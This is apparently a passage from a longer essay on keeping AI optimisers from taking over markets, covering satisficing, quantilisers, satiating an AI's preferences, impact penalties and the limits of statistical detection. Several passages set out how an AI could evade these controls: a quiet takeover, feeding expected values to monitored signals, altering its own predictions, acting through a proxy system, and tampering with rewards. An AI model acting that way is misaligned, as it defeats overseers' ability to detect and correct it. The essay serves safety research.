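One reply is to build an AI that stops searching once it finds a good enough plan. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, as behaviour organised around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. The clip AI could accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.98. Ordinary trade meets that threshold, so the AI has no need to look for a plan that gains the extra 0.0099.

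But taking control also meets the threshold, and the rule doesn't say which acceptable plan to take, so the outcome depends on the order in which the AI considers its options. The LessWrong index page *Utility functions* lists a 2011 post by Stuart Armstrong whose title is a blunter objection, "Satisficers want to become maximisers". One way this could happen is if building a maximiser, or becoming one, meets the threshold. The 2026 paper also notes that an organism's attitude to risk can change depending on whether it has met its goal. An AI that fell short of 0.98 might start to gamble, much like the one that dumped its clips.

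Quantilising chooses among acceptable plans by sampling. The designers start with a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each action if, for example, an ordinary human trader were choosing. The AI ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to P. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed formula for this rule, which implies that no set of actions becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. If catastrophic actions have a base probability of one in a million and q is 0.1, the AI picks one with probability at most one in 100,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples containing one rotten one. An apple drawn at random is very likely safe, but optimising as hard as possible for a faulty standard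 might select only bad apples.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. This is hard to answer for economic goals because ordinary traders sometimes rig markets. If 2% of ordinary plans for steadying a price involve a cartel, and all of those rank in the top tenth, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks a cartel plan 20% of the time. Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic, an AI that makes 1,000 independent decisions a day has about a 97% chance of making at least one catastrophic choice within a year.

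Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that such methods weaken optimisation and so restrict all planning, including planning that would have been harmless. The report does not expect the gain in safety to justify the loss of usefulness, though a developer who feared a market takeover might reasonably accept that loss.

Designers could instead supply the missing k by subtracting a cost of effort from the AI's utility. In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025), an agent's utility is a payment minus the cost of its action and minus κ(T), a cost that rises with its planning effort T. The agent stops planning when the marginal gain no longer exceeds the marginal cost.

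The charge must be set carefully. Suppose the price would stay in the band half the time if the AI did nothing, that ordinary trade takes 1,000 units of effort, and that control takes 1,100. At a charge of c per unit, the AI prefers trade to control if 100c > 0.0099, so c must be above 0.000099. It prefers trade to doing nothing if 0.99 − 1,000c > 0.5, so c must be below 0.00049. Any charge between those figures works. But if the AI finds a way to take control with only 1,010 units, c has to exceed 0.00099, and at that charge the AI would rather do nothing than trade, so no charge makes ordinary trade the best plan. A more capable AI is likely to find such shortcuts, and it may also be able to pass the work to another system whose effort isn't counted.

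### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

A more recent reply is to accept that a capable AI may maximise something and look for utility functions whose maximum is safe. A utility function can refer to the AI's own actions as well as the state of the world. For example, a trading AI could score 1 for each decision that matches what a skilled, profit-seeking trader would do. If the trader's choice would be illegal, the AI would instead score 1 for making no trade. It can earn full marks on every decision whatever the market does, so controlling the market would not raise its score.

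For clips, the goal could be to offer them for sale at one cent each morning, with the AI scored on making the offer and not on the resulting price. This removes the 0.0099 gain that made control worthwhile. It also loses much of what made the one-cent proposal attractive, because the AI can post its offer in a city with no buyers. Such goals may also be harder for developers to train, since a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, while a day's profit is known by evening.

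*Unforeseen maximum*, an article on goals whose true maximum surprises their designers, warns that real maxima are likely to be "strange, weird, and extreme". For example, an AI rewarded for matching a law-abiding trader might find an odd reading of the law that permits almost anything. The article favours conservative goals, which allow only a limited set of approved policies, over searching the widest possible set minus a list of forbidden ones. It also favours tasks of limited scope, for which designers may be able to identify an adequate safe plan without finding the best possible outcome.

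### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

The proposals so far assume that designers can choose what the AI aims at, but training may leave it with preferences nobody intended. Some of these could be easy to satisfy, such as a preference for a high mark from an automated grader. The case for satiation is that developers should grant such preferences as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. The AI would still have the same preferences, but it would not need to undermine developers' control to satisfy them.

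Suppose an AI would get a share r of what it prefers if it cooperated and the developers kept their promise, believes with probability b that they will keep it, and would get nothing if a takeover failed. It attempts a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds rb. At r = 0.99 and b = 0.9 this threshold is 0.891, but at b = 0.5 it is only about 0.5. Whether the AI believes the promise therefore matters as much as how much it is promised. Developers could find out what an AI would accept by offering it choices between a sure reward and a gamble, though it may not believe the offer or may hide what it prefers.

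Supporters of satiation also worry that when developers punish every unintended preference they detect, training against the misbehaviour they catch may teach the AI to avoid detection better without changing its preferences. Granting the preference removes the conflict that gives the AI a reason to hide it.

Satiation can backfire if the AI also has ambitions that take a lot of resources to satisfy, because those ambitions would then have more influence over its behaviour. A satiated AI might also work less hard. An AI almost certain of success would still exceed the bar, as it would with a price band.

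### Do trained systems respect a bound?

A bounded goal helps only if training produces a system that follows it. Maier and colleagues argue that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation guarantee some deviation from the stated objective, however well its designers wrote it. Metoyer (2026) gives a small demonstration in *Satisfied, Not Solving* using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

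The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simple grid world. Besides a reward for success, they received a satiation reward for relieving three artificial needs. This reward equalled the drop in D, the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so D started at 0.75. The satiation rewards over an episode added up to the starting D minus the final D, so they could total at most 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all the needs to zero.

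With the reset action, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without. Yet abandoning the task was never the best policy. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could have used the reset once or twice, still solved the task and scored at least 1.46. Agents solved the task in every run when each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, but in only 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01.

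The bound limited the reward from tampering, as intended, but the agents still failed to learn the better policy. Their behaviour stayed close to random, so they look more like poor learners than capable systems protecting a reward. Metoyer made the comparison with the best policy after the experiments had finished. Of the project's 23 hypotheses, 9 failed.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models more directly. It gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text tasks, with 10 trials of 100 steps for each model on each task. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target despite random changes. Another task had two independent quantities, each with its own target. At every step, the model chose how much to add to each quantity and received a reward that fell if it overshot.

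Both models largely succeeded when they had one target but often failed when they had two. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity close to its target but added more and more to the second, mostly increasing the addition by 5 each time until it reached 325. The second quantity ended 10,978 units above its target. In another trial, the same model performed well for about 40 steps, then kept adding 3 or 4 units to a quantity that needed none, which ended 227 units above its target.

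Another task offered diminishing rewards for two goods and let the model harvest at most 10 units per step across both, so a balanced harvest gave the highest reward. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a balanced harvest, but from the eleventh step it harvested only one good and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved the results considerably, although GPT-4o mini made the same mistake in at least one trial that included the hint.

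These results matter for goals with two targets, such as "sell clips at one cent and keep the price of steel where it was", but they don't show how often to expect failure. *BioBlue* gives selected examples without overall scores or failure rates, some trials went well to the end, and both models are old and small by 2026 standards. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a post about the same work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that failures began at different steps and affected different quantities, so averages would hide the pattern. That justifies showing individual trials, but they could still have counted the failures.

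It's also uncertain whether the models were maximising anything. The researchers suggest that the models may fall back on unlimited maximisation or may copy the pattern of their own recent answers. Doses of 15, 20 and 25 fit the second explanation at least as well, since a model that continues the sequence will overshoot any target without aiming for a large total.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested whether language model agents would stop querying an information source that kept failing. The agents typically answered only on their last action, whether they were told they had 8 or 16. With 16, they made roughly twice as many queries but were no more successful. The experiments mainly used small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and involved no economic target. Still, the agents treated a limit on effort as an amount to use up, which suggests that a compute budget may not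 make an AI stop once it has done enough.

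## Penalising the AI for changing economic variables

A price target does not penalise the AI for the damage it does in reaching that price. Adding a penalty for its impact on prices, production and trade can correct this.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's utility as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ is the number of points the AI loses per unit of change. With u = 0.6, R = 0.3 and μ = 1, the AI scores 0.6 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.3.

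Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded, with a maximum the AI can easily approach. In an earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong caps the score at a thousand paperclips. If u had no maximum, the AI could offset any penalty by producing enough clips. R is meant to have no upper limit, so that greater disruption always increases the penalty.

### The world in which the AI never started

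To measure the change it causes, the AI needs a baseline world to compare with the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. They make this a real possibility by sending the start-up signal down a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through, and ¬X ("not X") for the signal being lost.

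The AI then uses its own beliefs to compare the two cases. If it assigns probability 0.50 to steel costing more than $600 a tonne given ¬X, and 0.52 given X, it expects to have little effect on whether the price passes $600. If the second figure is 0.95, it expects to have a large effect. The comparison works even if the chance of a blocked signal is one in a billion, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

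The comparison depends on what people would do if the AI failed to start. They would probably just try again. If the AI expects a copy of itself to start a day later and take over the steel market, then taking over the market itself would count as no change. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this problem and point to separate methods for making an AI ignore such later attempts. They would also seal the AI in a box so that outsiders can't tell whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two cases would then come from the AI's decisions rather than its mere existence.

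### Billions of variables, loosely defined

The AI can't compare the two cases atom by atom, because every world with a running AI differs in some detail from every world without one. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group similar worlds together, which they call coarse-graining. They list many variables, round the values, and put two worlds in the same cell if all the rounded values match. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong's post adds the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses.

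The economic figures are on this list because an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing something on it. The approach doesn't assume that a higher Shanghai index is good for people. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables so that the AI would have to keep all of them in place at once.

The variables don't need exact definitions. The Shanghai figure could be whatever signal comes out of a certain wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry silence or noise, but the AI would still compare the signal it expects given X with the signal it expects given ¬X. Nobody has to collect the data either, because the AI estimates both signals. A goal of raising the index would need a much more exact definition, since an AI could meet it by feeding high numbers into the wire.

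An AI that had already taken over could feed the expected numbers into the wire to hide the change. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values, but they hope the penalty will deter it while it is still gaining that power.

Some variables must be left off the list because they reveal X too directly. One is the AI's own electricity use, though the whole county's use could be included if the AI's share is too small to detect in the total. Stock prices can also reveal X too directly. Armstrong imagines a company that develops safe AI and is about to go public just as it publishes the results of its first test. The AI can then predict that the Dow Jones index will differ between X and ¬X, so it does nothing.

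### What the formula catches and misses

One of the formulas Armstrong and Levinstein give for R is

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|,

where V is a list of values that defines one cell. The AI works out how much its being switched on changes the probability of each cell, and R is the largest of these changes.

R can be small even when the AI rules out every outcome that was possible without it. Suppose there are ten yes/no variables, which make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. One variable is whether the Shanghai exchange opens next year, and the other nine are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Without the AI, the exchange is certain to open, so the probability is spread evenly over 512 cells. With the AI, the exchange is certain to stay shut, so the probability is spread evenly over the other 512. Each cell has probability 1/512 in one case and zero in the other, so R is only 1/512, or about 0.002.

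R is large only when probability is concentrated in a few cells. If all ten variables were coin tosses without the AI, and the AI fixed them all, the probability of the cell it chose would rise from 1/1,024 to 1, and R would be about 0.999. The formula is therefore suited to guarding against an AI that forces the whole world into one planned state, but not one that wrecks a stock exchange and leaves everything else as uncertain as before.

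Longer lists of variables make this worse. With thirty variables, 29 of them coin tosses, closing the exchange gets a penalty of about one in 537 million. Armstrong and Levinstein expect extra variables to make it harder for the AI to get around the penalty, but under this formula, unpredictable ones reduce the penalty. The formula's value also can't exceed 1, so it doesn't provide the unlimited penalty they ask for, though they say "softer" versions of the maximum could work.

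Armstrong's post adds up the differences over all the cells instead. Closing the exchange then scores 2, the highest possible total. The drawback is that changing with certainty whether a circus raises its ticket price also scores 2, so the penalty doesn't distinguish the two. Armstrong wants a single deviation to count as much as many deviations, and compares the alternative to a guard who reports no intruder on any camera, except that camera 5 is broken.

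Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a version that measures how far the variables move:

D = E[max |φᵢ − φᵢᵇ|].

Here φᵢ is the value of variable i in the actual world and φᵢᵇ is its value in the baseline world. The AI takes the largest gap between the two across all variables and averages it over everything it is unsure about (E stands for this average). A 50% fall in the Shanghai index now counts ten times as much as a 5% fall. Designers still have to choose the units, because the formula doesn't determine how many points of the index are as serious as a one-cent change in the price of a clip.

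The average also includes differences that the AI didn't cause. If ten variables are set by coin tosses made independently in each world, the probability that they all match is 1/1,024, so D is about 0.999 even if the AI has no effect.

| Case, with ten yes/no variables | Largest change in one cell | Sum over all cells | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes nothing, all ten random | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
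| AI closes the exchange, other nine random | 0.002 | 2 | 1 |
| AI fixes all ten, which were random before | 0.999 | 1.998 | 0.999 |

Naiff and Goel offer the expected gap as one choice among many. Comparing the average of each variable would give the idle AI a score of zero and still catch the closed exchange. It would miss a clip price that used to sit at one cent and now swings between zero and two. (How to separate an AI's effects from ordinary market noise is a statistical problem in its own right.)

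### Setting the size of the penalty

Even a perfect measure of impact needs a suitable μ. An AI that makes clips might have three plans.

| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 0.5 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a modest factory | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Take over the clip market | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

The factory beats doing nothing if 0.6 − 0.3μ > 0, which means μ is below 2. It beats the takeover if 0.6 − 0.3μ > 1 − 0.8μ, which means μ is above 0.8. The AI therefore chooses the factory, as the designers want, for any μ between 0.8 and 2.

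Suppose the AI finds a quieter takeover, with R = 0.5. It then prefers the factory to the takeover only if 0.6 − 0.3μ > 1 − 0.5μ, which means μ > 2, but at those values it prefers to do nothing. No value of μ makes the AI choose the factory, just as no penalty on effort worked once the AI had a shortcut. A designer who lowers μ from a high value will see the AI go straight from idleness to a takeover.

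This is why it matters that the task is easy. If the modest factory scored 0.95 instead of 0.6, the AI could gain little more from a takeover. The usable range would then run from 0.25 to about 3.2, even against the quieter takeover.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider the obvious way to set μ, which is to start with a huge value and lower it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the designers might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing and then jump over the safe range on the next step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same point about any fixed step size. In the original example, a designer who starts at 9.5 and lowers μ in steps of 3 would go from 3.5 to 0.5, missing the safe range of 0.8 to 2. Halving μ each time would be sure to land in that range because its top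 is more than twice its bottom, but the designers wouldn't know this in advance. Naiff and Goel add that the designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, since the AI may foresee long-term harm that people can't.

Lindner and colleagues also note that μ can be seen as expressing a constraint. Stating the constraint directly sometimes works better. If the designers told the AI to maximise u while keeping R no higher than 0.4, it would run the factory even when the quieter takeover was available. No value of μ would achieve this. However, the designers would still have to know that 0.4 was a safe amount of impact.

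*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, suggests measuring impact against a small, familiar action, such as running a hypothetical device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The impact of that action becomes the unit, and designers give the AI a budget of a fixed number of units. For a trading AI, the unit might be the impact of buying one tonne of steel. This makes the penalty easier to interpret, but designers must still decide how large the budget should be.

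Lindner and colleagues mention testing a trading AI on past data as an example of how designers could refine a system before using it. Such a backtest can show what the AI would have earned, but not how far it would have moved the market, because recorded prices don't react to the AI's trades.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight on the penalty while the AI is working. They raise it after a harmful action and lower it after a safe one, by amounts that keep the long-run average loss at or below a chosen target. With a target of 1%, one full loss raises the weight by 99 times as much as one safe action lowers it. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it would allow about 100 full losses in 10,000 actions. That might be tolerable if the losses were coding errors, but one of them could be the collapse of a currency.

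A well-chosen penalty can still prevent some useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes tests in which language-model agents could grant favours that harmed an absent team. With a penalty for such harm, the rate of harm among favours set up as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the overall rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same margin.

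### Three baselines and the trouble with each

The world in which the AI never started is only one possible baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three. For example, steel might have cost $600 a tonne when the AI started. A new steelworks would have brought the price down to $500 if the AI had never acted, but the AI's purchases have kept it at $520, where it would stay if the AI stopped acting now.

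| Baseline | Comparison price | What the penalty gives the AI a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $600 | Buy steel, or hinder the new steelworks, to push the price back up |
| Inaction from the start | $500 | Push the price down by $20 to undo its earlier effect |
| Inaction from now on (stepwise) | $520 | Leave the price alone |

Under the starting-state baseline, the AI would work against a competitor that had nothing to do with its task. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and illustrate it with a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent with a starting-state penalty takes the sushi off the belt, because once the customer eats it, the world cannot return to its starting state.

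The inaction baseline removes that incentive but can lead to offsetting, in which the AI undoes its own work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts it back on the belt because the vase would have broken without the agent. In an economic version, an AI might earn 1 point for getting a failing clip factory through the winter. The factory would have closed without the AI, so each month it stays open departs from the baseline and the AI loses, say, 0.05 points. Over three years it would lose 1.8 points, so it does better to keep the factory open until it has collected its reward, then let it fail.

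Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the stepwise baseline to prevent this. At each moment, the AI compares acting with not acting, and pays for each change only once. When the factory has survived the winter, its survival is part of the new normal, and closing it would count as a change. (The AI has to forecast the later effects of each step, or it could escape the penalty by causing damage that appears after a delay.)

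But some offsetting is useful. If the AI buys too much steel for an order and drives up the price, people would want it to sell the surplus. A stepwise penalty penalises the AI for the price rise when it buys, whether or not it plans to sell later. If the penalty treats rises and falls alike, it also penalises the AI for bringing the price back down. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the AI compares its plan with inaction over a short period. It would then have a reason to undo temporary effects, but not to reverse old changes that people have since planned around.

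Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a motorway. Similarly, if an AI that processes a country's card payments stopped, shops would be unable to sell. Its designers would need another default, such as a gradual handover to human operators, and would have to show that it was safe.

### Stock tips that count as low impact

A penalty on economic change seems to rule out good financial advice, since people who follow it get rich and spend the money. Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting one kind of success from the penalty in advance.

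In their example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the start-up signal is blocked, a random device picks one instead. Later, the investors announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. Call a favourable announcement A. Without the AI, its probability is P(A|¬X) = 1/1,000. The penalty then compares only worlds in which A happens:

R = max |P(V|X, A) − P(V|¬X, A)|.

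The investors are rich in both cases, so their wealth no longer counts as an effect of the AI. If the AI can find a stock with a 5% chance of winning, it makes success fifty times as likely, ideally without changing what success looks like. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump".

They refer to the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. An AI told only to bring about the announcement could fake it. The penalty would discourage this, because a world in which poor investors announced a success would differ from one in which a random pick had really won.

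The formula needs some repair because it can make honest advice look like a large impact. Say the AI recommends stock 417, which it thinks has a 5% chance of winning. If the investors succeed with the AI's help, stock 417 has certainly won. If they succeed with a random pick, the chance that 417 won is still 5%. Honest advice therefore changes this probability by 0.95. The designers can remove this effect by comparing worlds in which the investors received the same recommendation as well as the same result, which is how Armstrong and Levinstein describe the comparison in words.

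More seriously, the penalty ignores the 95% of cases in which the pick fails. If the AI could raise its chance of success from 5% to 6% with a scheme that crashed the market whenever the pick failed, it would not be penalised for the crash. The designers could add a penalty that compares failures with failures. The advice itself would still be a risk, because a message exempt from the penalty could persuade its readers to do something dangerous.

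### Penalising gains in power

Turner argues in his post that impact "isn't about a list of variables". His alternative, attainable utility preservation, asks how an action changes the AI's ability to achieve many other goals. Turner and colleagues subtract

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

from the AI's reward. Qᵢ is the best score the AI could still get on goal i after acting or doing nothing, and λ plays the role of μ. Suppose an AI that does nothing could score 10 on one goal and 30 on another. If buying every clip maker would raise these scores to 16 and 38, the fraction is (6 + 8)/40 = 0.35. The AI pays for the extra power even if the price of clips never moves, so this penalty can discourage the kind of quiet market control that a list of prices would miss.

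In tests on small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent many side effects that nobody had described to the agent. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its own goal. Reaching it ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the other goals. The fraction was therefore 1, and the reward, 1 − λ, was negative.

The method is hard to apply to an economy because the AI would have to work out the best it could do on each of the other goals. Naiff and Goel also point out that the penalty covers only the AI's own abilities, so the AI could build a second system, or persuade a person, to gain power on its behalf. In a market, it might set up an independent company that buys the clip makers. A penalty on prices and output doesn't depend on who caused the change, which is one advantage of the long list of variables.

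### Does the AI force the world back into place?

A commenter on Armstrong's post, identified in the replies as Eliezer, objected that a large penalty could make the AI do more. It might use vast amounts of technology to cancel even small, accidental effects and return the world to the path it would have taken without the AI. In one example from the discussion, the AI's answer leads a researcher to end a relationship, and the AI then goes to extreme lengths to reunite the couple.

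The reply was that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1 point. It would use its vast technology only if the expected penalty for the effort were lower than that. This answers the objection if R reflects the effort and inaction incurs no penalty. The critics doubted the second condition, because refusing to answer can also have consequences. One defence is to make deliberate silence look identical to a blocked signal, so that people respond to both in the same way.

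Publicity is harder to deal with. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that news that the AI had done anything at all might affect economic policy and the future of AI. If it does, no useful action has a low impact, and no value of μ is safe. Small effects can also add up. A thousand trading AIs could each move the price of wheat by 0.1% and together double it or more, even though each had a low impact when measured individually. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch for one problem and not a general solution.

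### Harmless changes and harmful ones

An impact penalty can count good changes against the AI, as the cancer cure showed, and it can also favour harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI is penalised for every kilogram of waste it releases. The AI may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Increasing the penalty doesn't change that preference, and a large enough penalty shuts the plant down.

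The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Naiff and Goel recount an argument by Armstrong about an AI that slightly disturbs the Earth's orbit. Over a billion years, this would move so much mass that killing everyone would look trivial by comparison. Designers therefore have to use human values to choose the variables and their weights, even though the penalty was meant to spare them from specifying those values.

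The designers may not need to specify as much. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more about which changes are large than about which are good. A trade unionist and a banker might disagree about whether a new tariff was wise, but both would call a tenfold rise in food prices a major event. To be cautious, the designers could count a change as large if anyone affected would call it large. Overestimating a change would make the AI less useful, but that is usually safer than underestimating it.

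All of these measures rely on the AI's own predictions. Naiff and Goel worry that this gives the AI a reason to change its beliefs so that its plans appear to have little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that R could lose its meaning if the AI altered the way it calculates probabilities. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high value of R as a signal to ask the designers for guidance, instead of only subtracting R from the score. For example, a bank could require its trading AI to stop and call a human whenever it predicted a large effect on prices, but this safeguard would fail if the AI had changed its beliefs so that it predicted a small effect.

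## Telling the AI's effects apart from market volatility

An impact penalty based on prices requires the AI to predict, before acting, how much it will change them. This predicted effect would be easier to trust if overseers could compare it with the AI's realised effect. They could estimate the realised effect by forecasting a price on the assumption that the AI does nothing, then measuring the gap between that forecast and the actual price. However, market noise can hide a realised effect for decades. A predicted effect avoids the noise but includes only what the AI can foresee.

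### How long a slow change stays hidden

Suppose a share index has a standard deviation of 1% a day, and an AI adds 0.02% to its average daily change, or about 5% a year. The overseers test whether the average daily change differs from the one they forecast. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the usual significance level, and want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size, which statisticians call the test's power. The number of trading days they need is

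n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 1/0.02]² = 140² = 19,600.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With 252 trading days in a year, the wait is about 78 years, by which time the index would be about 50 times its level without the AI. After one year, the test has about a 6% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if the AI had done nothing.

The calculation assumes that daily changes are independent, that volatility stays constant, and that the overseers know exactly how fast the index would have grown without the AI. The last assumption is the least realistic. If their growth forecast were too low by 0.02% a day, they would see the same drift even without the AI, and waiting longer wouldn't reveal the mistake.

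More frequent data don't help either. If the overseers divided each day into 100 intervals, the shift per interval would fall to 0.0002% and the standard deviation to 0.1%. They would need 1,960,000 intervals, which is again 19,600 days.

| What the overseers have | Trading days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| An exact forecast of average growth | 19,600 | 78 |
| An estimate of average growth from an equally long period before the AI | 39,200 | 156 |
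| An unaffected index with a correlation of 0.9 | about 3,700 | 15 |
| An unaffected index with a correlation of 0.99 | about 390 | 1.5 |
| An exact forecast, and an AI that shifts the index by 0.2% a day | 196 | 0.8 |

Overseers can use an index that the AI doesn't affect, perhaps from another country, as a control group. If its correlation with the domestic index is 0.9, it accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance, so the overseers need only 19% as many days to detect the AI's effect. A forecast that accounted for 81% of the next day's movements would help just as much, but one is unlikely to be available, since anyone who had it could make a fortune trading on it. The foreign index is also unlikely to be free of the AI's influence when the same investors trade in both countries. If the AI shifted the foreign index half as much as the domestic one, the difference left to detect would shrink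 by almost half and the wait would more than triple.

Randomisation works much better where it is possible, though it isn't possible for a country's GDP. Suppose a retailer lets the AI set the prices of 500 products and picks another 500 at random as controls. If all 1,000 prices fluctuate independently by 1% a day, the retailer could detect a 0.02% daily shift in about 78 trading days.

Watching more variables also produces more false alarms. If an impact penalty covered a million variables, testing each at the 5% significance level would produce about 50,000 false alarms even if the AI had no effect. To expect only one false alarm in total, the overseers would have to make each test so strict that detecting the 0.02% shift would take about 82,000 trading days, or 326 years.

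Comparing realised prices with a forecast is still useful for detecting sudden changes. If the index normally moves by 1% a day, a 5% fall is obvious, although the overseers would have to work out who caused it. Changes in volatility can also be detected fairly quickly. If an AI reduced the standard deviation of the index's daily changes from 1% to 0.9%, a test with the same error rates could detect it in about 350 trading days, assuming that those changes are normally distributed.

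Researchers who study trading costs often use a square-root rule, by which a large order moves the price by roughly the daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of the day's trading. At 1% volatility, buying 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%. A 0.02% shift would take only 0.04% of the volume, or $40 million in a market where $100 billion changes hands each day. The rule is less reliable for such small orders, and part of the price change usually fades once the buying stops, so an AI would probably have to buy more to keep up the drift for years. Still, an ordinary investment fund could trade these amounts.

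### Hard to detect and still important

Armstrong and Levinstein consider using detectability to define impact. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, they argue, that person probably had very little impact. Their AI would estimate how easily an ideal observer, looking at the world perhaps 50 years later, could tell whether anyone had switched it on. The observer examines a growing random share of the evidence until, on average, it is more than ten times as likely in one case as in the other. (In their formula, R is this share, so an AI would lose more points the harder it was to detect. Designers would have to reverse it, for example by using 1 − R.)

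If the observer looks only at the share index, the average ratio passes ten after about 5,800 trading days, or 23 years. By then the AI would have roughly tripled the index. Armstrong and Levinstein want the observer to use every kind of evidence, which should reveal the AI sooner, but this example shows that a very important change can be hard to detect.

### Why the AI ignores effects it cannot foresee

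Using predicted effects avoids the long wait because the AI doesn't have to extract its effects from noisy prices. If it expects to raise the index by 0.02% a day, it can count that increase against itself on the first morning.

The AI doesn't count accidental effects that it can't foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this a high impact, because many minor events could have decided such a close election. Naiff and Goel make the same point about lifting a finger, which could affect the weather and change who is born by delaying a conception by seconds.

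*The mathematics of reduced impact* tells the AI to estimate the probability of an outcome with and without its action, and only then subtract. Suppose a hurricane will close one of 100 ports, each equally likely, and any action by the AI will reshuffle which one. Each port has a 1% chance of closing whether or not the AI acts, so every difference is zero. If the AI instead estimated the probability that its action would change which port closed, it would get 99% and treat every action as a disaster for some port. The post recommends separate estimates to avoid this.

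Arbital raises the worry that, if only foreseeable effects count, an AI could release poisons as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. Adding totals to the list of variables would partly solve this problem. Suppose an AI's pricing will bankrupt 1,000 of a country's 100,000 shops, but the AI can't tell which ones. Each shop's risk of bankruptcy rises by only one percentage point, but the AI can foresee the 1,000 extra bankruptcies. Totals don't help with harms the AI doesn't foresee at all, and counting only foreseeable effects gives it no incentive to look for them.

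### Deliberate butterfly effects

A butterfly effect is a large change that grows from a tiny one, as when a butterfly's wingbeat leads to a hurricane. An AI that can predict such chains could use them deliberately. One answer in a LessWrong discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, warns that failing to penalise butterfly effects may give the AI an incentive to cause them. In Arbital's example, if every action rearranges the atmosphere anyway, the AI might as well rearrange it to put a hurricane where one would be useful.

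The natural reply is that a deliberate effect is one the AI foresees. If the AI can send the hurricane to a chosen port with 95% probability, that port's risk rises from 1% to 95%, and a penalty based on the AI's own beliefs includes this change of 94 percentage points. Armstrong and Levinstein see the AI's ignorance as an advantage because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones.

The reply fails if overseers calculate the penalty from their own, weaker predictions. A model from the discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact* shows how large the gap can be. One participant treats a hurricane as the result of a great many small events, any one of which would reverse the outcome, like switches that all control the same lamp. If an observer is right about each of m switches with probability a, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting the lamp correctly is

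½ × [1 + (2a − 1)^m].

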